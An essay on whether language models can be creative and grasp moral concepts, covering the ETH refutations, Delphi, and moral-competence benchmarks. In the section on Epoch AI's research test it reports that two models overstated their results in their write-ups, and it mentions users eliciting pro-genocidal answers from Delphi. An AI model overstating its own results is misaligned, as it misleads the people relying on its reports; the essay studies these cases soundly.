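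Tang and colleagues compared seven kinds of imagination with nine kinds of hallucination under three ways of scoring, which gave 189 correlations across the models. After corrections for the number of comparisons and for general ability, 23 remained significant, and 22 of them were negative. For example, models that were better at writing stories from a fact sheet added fewer unsupported details.

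The 22 results involve only nine different pairs, because the same pair can survive under more than one way of scoring. One of the three ways also subtracts part of the hallucination score from the imagination score, and vice versa, which can by itself produce a negative correlation. If the two scores were unrelated and equally spread out, subtracting a fifth of each from the other would give a correlation of about −0.38. The raw scores avoid this problem, and six negative correlations, between −0.51 and −0.60, survived when they were used. But those six depend more on which companies' models are included.

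People's judgments support the pattern only weakly. Two annotators rated 6,640 responses, and the overall correlation between imagination and hallucination in their ratings was −0.14, compared with −0.41 for the program. The annotators' correlation is too close to zero to be sure of its direction.

Tang and colleagues overstate their results when they call imagination an antidote to hallucination. A model that follows instructions well will invent where the prompt allows it and stop where it doesn't, so it can do well on both measures without either affecting the other. They acknowledge that finding a cause would require an intervention, such as training a model to hallucinate less in one respect and checking whether its imagination changes. Their results do count against the idea that a more imaginative model must be less reliable. However, they switched off the models' reasoning modes,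 so the pattern may differ when models reason before answering.

### Twenty-five models and a river

A response can be imaginative by Whiteboard's standard and still resemble what other models would write. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected answers to open-ended requests. For one request, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers fell into two groups, a larger one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver. Models repeated themselves, and models from different companies gave similar answers.

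The experiment tested what models from 2025 or earlier wrote by default. Asking for a metaphor nobody else would think of might have produced more variety. Still, the lack of variety is a problem for anyone who measures creativity by distance from common human answers, because an answer that few people give can score well even if every model gives it.

Similar training data are one likely cause, and post-training may be another, since it rewards what raters tend to like. Langland-Hassan thinks general-purpose models may lack an individual perspective because they learn from everything indiscriminately. He expects that models trained on a narrow, carefully chosen body of work might seem to have more of one.

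### Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Mathematics and computer science provide a harder test of the recombination claim, because experts can usually tell whether a result is new. In March 2026, the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had worked on for several weeks. He called this a dramatic advance in "automatic deduction and creative problem solving" (quoted in Willison, 2026). By the autumn, AI systems were answering questions that whole fields had relied on.

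One of them concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "*x* is true or *y* is false or *z* is true", each involving three variables, and the problem is to decide whether any assignment of true and false meets all of them. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ assignments to try, which is 1,024 for 10 variables and about 10³⁰ for 100. People had found faster methods, but the time these took still grew exponentially. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that this is unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) says that for some fixed δ > 0, solving 3-SAT takes at least

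$$2^{\delta n}$$

steps. Hundreds of papers used it to argue that other problems are hard too.

Refuting the hypothesis requires an algorithm whose running time is 2 to a power that grows more slowly than *n*, written 2^o(n). Anthropic published one on 26 October 2026, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and said that an internal Claude model had found its core on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI also announced a refutation on 26 October. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's model had also found its proof on 16 October, and the company checked it in Lean the next day. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* adds that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

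Both algorithms count the solutions instead of merely looking for one. This sounds harder, but sums can be rearranged. Take two short conditions, "*x* or *y*" and "*y* or *z*". Let *f* be 1 when the first holds and 0 when it doesn't, and let *g* do the same for the second. The number of solutions is then

$$\sum_{x,y,z} f(x,y)\,g(y,z) = \sum_{y}\Big(\sum_{x} f(x,y)\Big)\Big(\sum_{z} g(y,z)\Big)$$

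If *y* is true, *x* and *z* can each be anything, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 solutions. If *y* is false, *x* and *z* must both be true, which gives one more. The total is 5, and we didn't have to list all eight assignments.

Specialists call this contracting a tensor network, and it was a standard method. When many conditions share variables in a tangled way, the intermediate results can become exponentially large. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's proof gets its best bounds by contracting tensor networks. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) describes Anthropic's algorithm as part of a class of computations that includes contraction as a special case.

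Neither algorithm will help anyone solve a real puzzle. Ignoring constants, the exponent in OpenAI's bound is *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which is about 0.71*n* for a million variables and still 0.36*n* for 10¹⁰⁰ variables. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* estimates that Anthropic's algorithm, after improvements, overtakes the best earlier methods only beyond about 2^8,600,000,000 variables, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

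The refutations are valuable for their effect on theory. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) proposes that researchers rebuild their results on an older, weaker hypothesis from 1990. Paturi, one of the people best placed to judge the news, told AFP that his first reaction was surprise, in an interview published in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Ryan Williams, a leading researcher who had long publicly doubted the refuted hypothesis, said he felt vindicated.

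So the result is historically new, surprising and valuable. A blurry copy of the research literature would have contained the hypothesis, which researchers kept assuming, but not an algorithm that refutes it. Williams's doubts, tensor networks and the other ingredients were already in the literature, but most human mathematics also combines known ingredients. If this counts as recombination, then recombination can overturn an assumption that experts relied on for a quarter of a century, and we can no longer infer what models can't find from the claim that they "only" recombine.

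The claim could still be true of models trained only to predict text. The companies' internal models have almost certainly been through extensive post-training, so their success doesn't show what a model without it could do. Two companies' models also found the same result on the same day. This may be a coincidence, or similar models working on the same famous problems may now tend to find similar results, just as they tend to produce similar metaphors about time.

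### When ideas are hard to check

Models have done much worse at inventing methods for AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

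The obvious explanation is that proofs are easy to check. A system can propose an argument, find that a step fails and try another. In August 2026, Anthropic described Claude searching this way while working on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Claude first tried 650 ideas without success. In a second attempt, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and found a new lower bound, a more modest result than settling the hypothesis. Developers can also use checkable problems in post-training, where they can automatically reward huge numbers of right answers.

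The model has to supply the good ideas, because the checker can only reject bad ones. It can't do this just by guessing, since there are far too many possible proofs. Claude's second attempt followed 650 failures, which is a lot of failed ideas for a mathematician but a tiny fraction of the arguments Claude could have written down.

Checkability can't be the whole explanation either, because the outcome of Epoch's task, whether a method improves training, was also measurable. The checks differ in cost and quality. A training run is expensive, its result is noisy, and a disappointing result may not reveal which part of the idea was wrong. An overstated write-up is also much less likely to affect a proof checker's result, though Lean confirms only the formal statement it receives, and someone still has to make sure that this statement matches what the paper claims.

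The newer models already had the human method and still fell short, so carrying it out must have been hard in itself. Part of the difficulty may therefore have had nothing to do with new ideas.

The comparison also involves different models. Internal systems refuted the ETH, while Epoch tested models that now have successors. More importantly, Epoch set its task in advance and reported the failure, while companies tend to announce the problems their models solve. Outsiders don't know how many other famous problems the same systems failed to solve in October. I think easy, exact checking explains much of the gap, but a fair test would give the same models a fixed list of problems in both areas and count the failures.

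### Does creativity require an agent?

Some philosophers think creativity requires intentional agency, so they would deny that any of these systems was creative, however good its proofs. In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) take intentional agency to mean acting on goals that one consciously represents and desires, and they argue that creativity doesn't require it.

The usual argument for the condition comes from Berys Gaut. Suppose you accidentally knock over some paints in a studio, and they spill onto a canvas and form a beautiful, original picture. You wouldn't have been creative, because the picture was pure luck. Dustin Stokes and Elliot Paul add that "creative" is a term of praise, and that we praise only those who are responsible for what they did. That would explain why it sounds like nonsense to call a sunset creative.

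Langland-Hassan answers that a result can be neither intended nor lucky. If you strum a guitar tuned to an open chord, the notes don't harmonise by accident, although the guitar has no intentions. He thinks training tunes a neural network in a similar way. He also thinks experience and genes tuned Neil Young, who has said that he stops writing a song as soon as he starts trying to think.

Pearson and colleagues like this idea but find it incomplete. A tuned machine might produce one good painting and break down, or produce the same painting for ever. They propose that creativity is an ability, meaning that the system's organisation would let it produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not at random. On this view, intentions matter because they are evidence of the ability. If someone says what they are going to paint and then paints it, they probably didn't do it by accident. Knowing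 what a system was built to do is also evidence, as is a record of repeated success. A black box that kept producing masterpieces would therefore count as creative even if it couldn't explain anything.

This deals with Gaut's example better than the agency condition does, because the person who knocked over the paints couldn't do it again. It also fits the recent discoveries. A proof as long as the one of Valiant's conjecture is very unlikely to be a fluke, and it wasn't an isolated success. OpenAI had released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October, by Enter.co's count.

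Other parts of their case are less convincing. They show that the phrase "creative AI" has become much more common in books and news, but the phrase can name a kind of software or appear in a sentence denying that AI is creative, as they partly admit. They also require creative production to be directed at a goal, yet they say people call evolution creative because it has proven able to produce new forms of life. Evolution has no goals, so they can't keep both the requirement and the explanation.

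The argument from praise is harder to dismiss, though we can admire a proof without giving anyone credit for it. If calling a system creative means that it deserves credit, some kind of agency does seem necessary. Agency isn't needed if "creative" means that the system can reliably find new and valuable things, which is the meaning that matters to the claim that models can only recombine.

We also can't be sure that these systems lack intentions. An interpretationist could say that Claude was trying to solve the problem, since that is the easiest way to explain why it dropped 650 failed ideas and divided the work among 60 copies. This wouldn't satisfy anyone who, like Pearson and colleagues, defines intentional agency as requiring consciousness.

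Amy Kind instead asks for an account of how the maker came up with the work. We know that other people use their imagination partly because they can describe what went on in their minds, and she suggests that judgments about machines may have to wait until machines can do this too. Models readily produce such accounts, but the accounts may be wrong. When Langland-Hassan asked GPT-4 to explain a poem it had written, the reply described choosing an ABAB rhyme scheme, although the poem rhymed AABB.

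Impagliazzo told AFP that he would have preferred a human to refute his hypothesis, someone who could explain their thought process, which he said is often worth more than the solution. Part of that value doesn't depend on the explanation being accurate, because a model's account of its search could be wrong at every step and still describe a way of thinking that researchers can use on the next problem.

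## What it takes to grasp a moral concept

A proof checker can reject a bad step in a model's argument, but there is no comparable check for whether a remark was cruel. We need to decide what grasping a moral concept involves before we ask whether models do it.

Someone who rejects traditional sexual morality can often predict what their grandmother will call lewd. They know how she uses the word, but they don't judge anything to be lewd themselves. Judging is also different from being moved by the judgement. A person may sincerely think it wrong to lie to a friend and still do it without feeling guilty. Knowing how people use "wrong", judging that something is wrong, and being moved by that judgement usually go together in adults, so we rarely need to distinguish them, but a language model might have some of them without the others.

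### Cruelty and tact

Calling an act wrong condemns it but gives little idea of what happened. Calling it cruel also conveys that somebody suffered and that the person responsible enjoyed it or didn't care. Philosophers call "wrong" a thin concept and "cruel" a thick one, because "cruel" both describes and evaluates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces the label to Bernard Williams, who wrote in 1985 that thick concepts are both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". Whether an act is cruel depends on what happened, and its cruelty is usually a reason not to do it.

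The British philosopher R. M. Hare defended the simplest account, in which a thick concept has two separate parts, a neutral description and an attitude. If this is right, a model could learn the description from examples and apply "cruel" correctly without condemning anything or understanding why anyone does.

John McDowell argued in 1981 that we can't always separate the two parts. He was criticising Hare's theory of value and wasn't writing about machines. Applied to "cruel", his argument goes like this:

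1. If "cruel" combined a neutral description with an attitude, someone could learn the description on its own.
2. That person could then predict which new acts a community would call cruel, without even trying to understand why its members condemn them.
3. But cruel acts may have nothing in common that a neutral description could capture. Their similarity may be visible only to someone who has some grasp of what is bad about them.
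4. If so, the outsider's predictions would fail in new cases, and "cruel" doesn't divide into the two parts.

Philosophers call the feature in step 3 shapelessness. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, illustrates it with tact. You can be tactful by slipping out of a conversation unnoticed, or by staying and drawing attention to yourself. Interrupting is usually rude, but it can be tactful if it saves the speaker from a blunder. Tactful acts needn't all share an ordinary feature, so even if we listed every tactful act so far in neutral terms, we couldn't use the list to classify the next one. Tact still isn't random, because two acts can't differ in tact unless they also differ in some ordinary respect, such as who was listening.

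Hare replied that a "hard-bitten" person who doesn't value kindness could still predict whom others will call kind. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, points out that McDowell never denied this. McDowell's outsider lacks the community's values and also makes no attempt to make sense of them. Williams thought an observer could anticipate how people use a concept without sharing their values, as long as the observer grasped its evaluative point in imagination.

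Step 3 is still open to doubt. Blomberg considers the whole argument weak because it relies on an intuition about what an imaginary outsider could learn. Simon Blackburn thinks "cruel" has a neutral pattern, although "funny" doesn't. Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that factors that aren't specific to evaluation can explain shapelessness. The word "game", for instance, covers chess, solitaire and catch, and nobody needs particular values to learn it.

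Blomberg also mentions a reply based on neural networks. In 1998, Jonathan Dancy argued that they show how a natural creature could master a shapeless concept. A network learns from examples and doesn't need to find one feature that all the examples share.

McDowell's argument is awkward for sceptics about language models. Suppose a model reliably applies "cruel" to new cases. A sceptic who follows McDowell can't explain this by saying that the model learned only a neutral pattern, because McDowell argues that there may be no such pattern to learn. To give that explanation, the sceptic has to accept Hare's view that the pattern exists.

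### A reader rather than an outsider

McDowell's outsider has only neutral descriptions to work from, whereas a language model learns from text full of evaluation. In that text, people accuse each other of cruelty, deny it, make excuses and apologise. Novelists show how a remark hurt someone, and advice columnists explain why a reader was right to be upset. The training text therefore contains much of what neutral descriptions leave out, but only as other people's evaluations.

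Working through an unfamiliar example helps. Paul's adult son no longer speaks to him. Every year on Paul's birthday, his ex-wife, Ruth, sends him a warm and truthful letter about how well their son is doing. Is she being cruel?

The letters hurt Paul, but that alone doesn't make them cruel, since dentists hurt people too. If he asked for news, sending it is probably kind. If Ruth caused the estrangement with a lie and enjoys reminding Paul of what he has lost, the letters are cruel, and their warmth makes them worse. If she has never wondered how he feels about them, "thoughtless" seems a better word.

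If we define cruelty neutrally, as causing unwanted pain and enjoying it, we get some cases wrong. A prison guard can be cruel out of indifference, and a boxer who enjoys landing a punch usually isn't cruel. The worst version of the letters and mocking someone's stammer both turn something a person can't help into a weapon against them. This explanation helps, but "weapon" already suggests that Ruth is mistreating Paul. Hare would expect us to find a neutral replacement eventually, while McDowell would expect every replacement to need correcting too.

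A model could reach the right answer through the same comparison, because people have written a lot about kindness that hurts. If it did so reliably across many unfamiliar cases, it would have at least some of what Williams's observer has. That wouldn't mean the model condemns Ruth, since the observer needn't share the community's values. But the line between grasping an evaluative point in imagination and accepting it isn't sharp, and Blomberg complains that nobody has explained the difference clearly.

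*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) examined how models represent moral concepts internally. It used Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts people's moral concerns into categories such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. The researchers trained a separate probe for each of six categories and compared the resulting directions. They studied base models, so anything they found came from learning to predict text rather than from post-training. The directions formed an organised arrangement that was stable in models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, but the researchers found no evidence of the structure that moral psychology predicts.

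Models trained on prediction seem to learn more than a single distinction between moral and non-moral text. The missing structure is harder to interpret, because the psychological theory may be wrong about people too. A model could also have these directions without using them to decide whether Ruth is cruel.

### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a system that gave short moral verdicts on situations people typed in. It shows how far a model can get by learning from people's judgements. Its developers took a language model they had already trained on commonsense questions and trained it further on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. They compiled these from existing datasets, where the judgements came from crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021).

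Delphi could take some account of context. It answered that killing a bear is wrong, killing one to save a child is okay, and killing one to please a child is wrong. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* adds that Delphi called it bad to ignore a phone call from your boss, but justifiable if you are in a meeting.

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, reports that Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgements on 92.8% of new examples, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. The comparison favours Delphi, which had trained on judgements from the same datasets, while GPT-4 received no examples. GPT-3, an older and weaker model, improved from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included examples. Part of Delphi's advantage therefore probably came from familiarity with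 how these crowdworkers answer.

Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations in which added details might change the verdict. Delphi's answers always shifted in the same direction as people's, and the shifts matched in both direction and size 74.5% of the time.

The public soon found worse answers. According to the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi answered that spending $15 million on your children's Christmas presents was okay, although $15 billion was wasteful. Visitors also got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and a disclaimer appeared on the website within days. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi could make mistakes that people rarely make on unusual questions, such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs". Perhaps phrases like "creates jobs" usually came with favourable judgements in the training data. Anyone with even an observer's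 grasp of why genocide is wrong would know that creating jobs can't justify it.

Jiang and colleagues then tested Delphi for prejudice with 8,094 statements about human rights, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, most often those about poor or homeless people. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, it disagreed with only 0.2%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Delphi had learned what people aspire to. The original wording is also ambiguous, since it could refer to the rights people ought to have or the rights they actually enjoy, so some of the 1.3% may reflect how the world treats poor people rather than a view about how it should treat them.

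### Why an average isn't a norm

*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) objects to systems like Delphi, however accurate they are. Developers typically train such a system to predict people's judgements of situations, using the same kind of loss as in next-token prediction. Suppose ten people judge the same act, and seven answer "okay" while three answer "wrong". The loss is lowest, at 6.1, when the model gives "okay" a probability of 0.7. The loss rises to 32.3 if the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.99, even if the three dissenters are right. At best, then, the model learns what these people would have answered at the time.

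The majority can be badly mistaken about morality. Talat and colleagues mention past defences of slavery, and hostility to Roma people, which most of the population shares in some parts of Europe today. They contrast moral questions with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average was very close to the truth. The ox has a weight that we can check, and they call it a category error to treat morality the same way.

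Their objection doesn't depend on this last claim. Averaging worked for the ox because some guesses were too high and others were too low. If everybody had learned to judge weight using the same faulty scale, the average would have been wrong. Likewise, the average judgement of people who share a prejudice can be wrong even if there are moral facts.

Delphi's developers say that it describes people's judgements and doesn't prescribe anything. But when Delphi answers "it's wrong", it gives a verdict on the act. A description would be something like "most of the people we asked would call this wrong". Talat and colleagues argue that a system that gives verdicts can't avoid creating and reinforcing norms. Delphi had learned how some people use "wrong", and it presented that usage as a judgement.

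Jiang and colleagues accept that judgements collected from a crowd need correcting. They follow the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 looking for patterns in people's judgements about cases, and later argued that principles of justice should also correct those judgements. In one experiment they combined Delphi with ten moral rules, such as "do not kill". This improved accuracy by 3.7% on morally charged questions designed to be difficult and reduced it by 2.0% on ordinary ones. But someone had to choose the rules, and we can't work out from the average of the crowd's judgements which rules should override it.

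Talat and colleagues also think that ethics depends on debate, which Delphi couldn't take part in. This criticism applies less to current chatbots, which can give reasons and respond to objections. But the point about responsibility still applies, because we can't hold a model accountable for its verdict, and it is unclear who should be accountable instead.

### Moral Twin Earth

Delphi's developers would have a better answer to Talat and colleagues if "wrong" referred to whatever property governs how people use the word. A model that tracked usage closely enough would then also track wrongness. Richard Boyd defended a theory of this kind, in which moral words get their reference through causal connections, much as "water" does.

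Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons objected in the early 1990s with a variation on Putnam's Twin Earth. In the example in *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), our use of "right" is governed by whether an act maximises happiness, so on the causal theory "right" refers to maximising happiness. The people of an imagined planet are very much like us and also use "right" to praise acts and decide what to do, but a different property governs their use, such as whether an act fulfils certain duties.

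Suppose that breaking a promise would make people slightly happier overall. We call it right, and the people on Moral Twin Earth say it isn't. We and they seem to really disagree. But on the causal theory both statements are true, because our word "right" and theirs refer to different properties. This kind of account is plausible for "water", which refers to H₂O here and to XYZ on Putnam's planet. Horgan and Timmons conclude that moral words don't get their reference in the way "water" does.

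*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* reports that many philosophers think the objection is fatal to any theory it applies to, but proposes a way out. Jorn Sonderholm has argued that our intuitions about the example are unreliable. Horgan and Timmons defend those intuitions in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

Horgan and Timmons aimed their argument at Boyd, but it also challenges the idea that a language model borrows the reference of "wrong" from its community. Under externalism, a model can inherit the reference of "Peano" or "water" because the community's history has already fixed it. If Horgan and Timmons are right, such a history doesn't settle what "wrong" means. We and the people on Moral Twin Earth share the word's practical role in blaming people and deciding what to do.

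If we train one model on our writing and another on theirs, the models will give opposite verdicts on the promise, and readers will take the verdicts to conflict. So the models' sentences may still inherit their ordinary moral meaning, just as a photocopied pamphlet that calls slavery wrong still condemns slavery. But that condemnation is the author's, not the photocopier's. For a model itself to condemn something, the word "wrong" would presumably need to play a practical role in what the model does.

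### The amoralist

According to motivational internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that an act is wrong has at least some motivation not to do it. The usual counterexample is the amoralist, who agrees that stealing is wrong and can explain why, but doesn't care at all. Opponents of internalism think the amoralist makes the same judgement as everyone else but lacks the desire to act on it. Internalists answer that the amoralist is only reporting that other people call stealing wrong, not judging it wrong. Many internalists make exceptions for cases such as weakness of will, where someone's motivation fails them.

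This dispute is about people, but a base model resembles the amoralist in some ways. Depending on the prompt, it can continue a sermon against theft or a burglar's cheerful memoir. An internalist can say that the model knows how people use "wrong" but judges nothing to be wrong. An opponent of internalism can't conclude that the model makes no moral judgements just because it isn't motivated to act on them, but would still need some reason to think that it makes any.

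Post-training complicates the comparison because it gives models fairly stable tendencies to refuse some requests and to explain the refusals in moral terms. If motivation only requires a tendency to act on one's judgements, a post-trained model might have it, but only if its judgements produce its refusals. Developers could have taught a model to call fraud wrong and, separately, to refuse to help with fraud. That model would still be an amoralist, because its judgement that fraud is wrong would play no part in its refusal.

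Some versions of internalism apply only to beings with certain capacities. McDowell discusses López de Sa's formulation, on which, if something is good, *we* would desire it under suitable conditions. McDowell argues that imagining ourselves without the relevant capacities doesn't refute this formulation. By the same reasoning, a model that lacks those capacities and is never moved by anything wouldn't refute it either.

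### Does moral judgement require feeling?

Sentimentalists hold that moral judgement depends on feelings such as sympathy and resentment. *Naturalism and Normativity* names David Hume and Adam Smith as examples and contrasts them with Immanuel Kant, who thought their view tied morality too closely to human inclinations and based it on practical reason instead.

The claim could mean that people would never have developed moral concepts without feelings. This is plausible, but it wouldn't stop a model from learning those concepts from what people wrote. A stronger version is that judging cruelty wrong partly consists in feeling disapproval, or in being disposed to feel it. If so, a system that can't feel anything can't make moral judgements, however well it predicts ours.

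There is good evidence that models represent emotions in some sense. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found directions for emotions in models' activations that were consistent across layers, datasets and languages. Intervening on the activations shifted the models towards a chosen emotion across languages. Even in Hindi, where the models did worst, the shift averaged about 50%. So the models both contain information about emotions and use it.

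*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) gives reasons not to treat such states as the model's own emotions. A state can influence what a model writes without the model feeling anything. It may also represent someone else's emotion, as when a model writing about a frightened sailor must represent the sailor's fear. A model could also learn how fear, anger and shame are related just by predicting text, because human writing already contains those relations.

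According to *Functional Emotion Without Character*, stronger evidence would be a structure that tracks the system's own history and circumstances, and that the emotion concepts in its training text can't fully explain. For guilt, this could be a state that becomes active when a model has itself misled a user, but not when it reads about someone else doing so. Finding such a state wouldn't show that the model felt guilty. But if changing the state also changed whether the model corrected its lie, a sentimentalist who doesn't insist on conscious feeling would have some evidence of guilt.

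## Telling moral competence from correct answers

A model that calls Ruth's letters to Paul cruel may have noticed that they use his estrangement from his son against him, or it may have reproduced the verdict people usually reach about such letters. Moral performance is giving morally appropriate answers, and moral competence is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues drew this distinction in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026) and argued that existing tests can't establish competence.

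Evidence of good performance is easy to find. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), people rated a language model's moral evaluations as better than human-written ones. But an AI system that helps allocate organ transplants will have to assess patients unlike any in its training text. A system that responds to need and to the chance of survival should handle those cases better than one that repeats typical answers. Haas and colleagues therefore think competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale.

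May, a philosopher, also told his university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), that he doesn't believe current AI systems have moral competence, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

### Three problems for any test

According to *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics*, we can't tell from a chatbot's ethical advice alone whether the model reasoned its way to it or repeated something from its training data. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. The standard test questions and discussions of their answers are online.

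As a remedy, they propose adversarial testing, with new questions designed so that a model can't answer them correctly by imitation. One question involves artificial insemination that makes a man both father and half-brother to a child. This could happen if an infertile man and his wife used sperm from the man's own father. A model that matched the story to familiar ones might condemn it as incest, although no relatives had sex.

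They call another problem moral multidimensionality, meaning that many considerations bear on a case and the importance of each depends on the other details. It is usually wrong to lie to your spouse but usually fine if you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. So researchers should also look for positive evidence of competence by varying the details of each question, both relevant and irrelevant. They should vary the wording and format too, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice.

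The remaining problem is that reasonable people disagree about morality, both within and between cultures, so there is often no agreed answer to grade against. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) suggests testing instead whether a model is reasonable. A reasonable model would give verdicts within an acceptable range, support them with adequate reasons and treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes would be understandable.

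### A lie about Friday night

Leah tells her husband, Omar, that she has to work late on Friday, when she is really preparing his surprise party. Suppose a model judges that the lie is fine. We then change one detail at a time. In one version, the lie is about Thursday instead of Friday. In another, Leah spends the evening at a casino, losing their savings.

| Verdict when the day changes | Verdict when the reason for the lie changes | What this suggests |
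|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | The model responds to the reason and ignores the day, as a competent judge would |
| Same | Same | The model ignores the reason for the lie |
| Different | Different | The model may be reacting to any change in the text |
| Different | Same | The model is responding to the wrong detail |

Models sometimes give different answers to an identical question, so we would have to ask about each version several times.

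Even the best result is weak evidence of competence, because people have written a lot about both surprise parties and gambling. In a harder version, burglars once hid in Omar's flat, and he has asked Leah never to let people jump out at him. The lie now looks much worse, and few texts combine these details. If the model condemns the lie, we still have to check that it doesn't condemn every story with burglars in it. We could do this by adding to the original story that burglars once robbed the bakery that made the cake, a detail that a competent judge would ignore.

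The day can matter too. If Friday is the anniversary of Omar's brother's death, a party that night might be thoughtless. So researchers can't make a permanent list of irrelevant details. They have to use their own moral judgement in every case, much as McDowell's account of concepts like "cruel" suggests.

### Finding what matters

Few studies have tested models in this way. Snoswell and colleagues reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical abilities of language models. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference standard such as crowdworkers' judgements, as Delphi's developers did. Only 28 checked whether a model was consistent across repeated questions or similar cases. Almost all the papers used cases from which most irrelevant details had already been removed, which Snoswell and colleagues compare to doing 99% of the work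 for the model.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments suggesting that the tidying helps. In the first, six models and a group of ordinary people answered questions about 12 published scenarios. They had to identify the morally relevant features, explain how much each mattered and why, reach a conclusion, and name any further information they would want. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers without knowing who had written them. No model did significantly worse than people on any question.

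The second experiment used 12 new scenarios with irrelevant details and without morally loaded words such as "steal". This time 586 people compared the answers. Kilov and colleagues estimated a score β for each model relative to the human answers, and the chance that a rater prefers the model's answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta}}$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chance of beating a person's answer about which features mattered morally fell from 53% to 41% (β fell from 0.14 to −0.35).

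| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference from people |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference from people |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference from people | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference from people | No clear difference from people |

All of these models are now old. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to them, because the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each scenario but used each model's first answer. The new scenarios also differed from the published ones in several ways, so the models may have done worse because of the irrelevant details or because they could no longer draw on discussions of familiar cases.

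Professional philosophers also took part in the second experiment, and raters did not prefer their answers to other people's. Philosophical training may not help with everyday cases, or it may help in ways that ordinary raters don't reward, in which case their preferences are a poor measure of moral skill.

Some of the same researchers got a more favourable result with newer models and a much larger test. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 generated cases. The models listed the morally relevant features of each case, first without a distraction and then with an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat added. A program measured how similar the two lists were in meaning. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content stayed much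 the same.

This method has the advantage of needing neither human raters nor a model as judge, but a model that makes the same mistake twice also passes. The researchers rely on earlier studies for evidence that models do well on cases without distractions. Similarity is a rough measure, since "she agreed to it" and "she never agreed to it" are similar sentences with opposite moral significance. The test covers only the irrelevant details in Leah's story, so it doesn't show what the models would do if a relevant detail changed.

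### Scoring the steps

Another approach grades the reasoning rather than the verdict. For *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. In one, you must decide whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. Each criterion describes something that good reasoning should include or avoid, and is weighted by importance. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets.

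The researchers applied this to the reasoning that 14 models wrote out before answering. On average, the models met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review by Seth Lazar's MINT Lab, took results like these to mean that models had learned to sound inoffensive without learning the reasoning that would justify their answers.

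Lazar has since become more optimistic. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that such scores can't be interpreted without a human comparison, which was missing because the philosophers wrote criteria while the models wrote answers. So they asked models to write criteria too. On 100 scenarios, the criteria from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had included, whereas the same models' ordinary answers had scored 68 to 72 out of 100.

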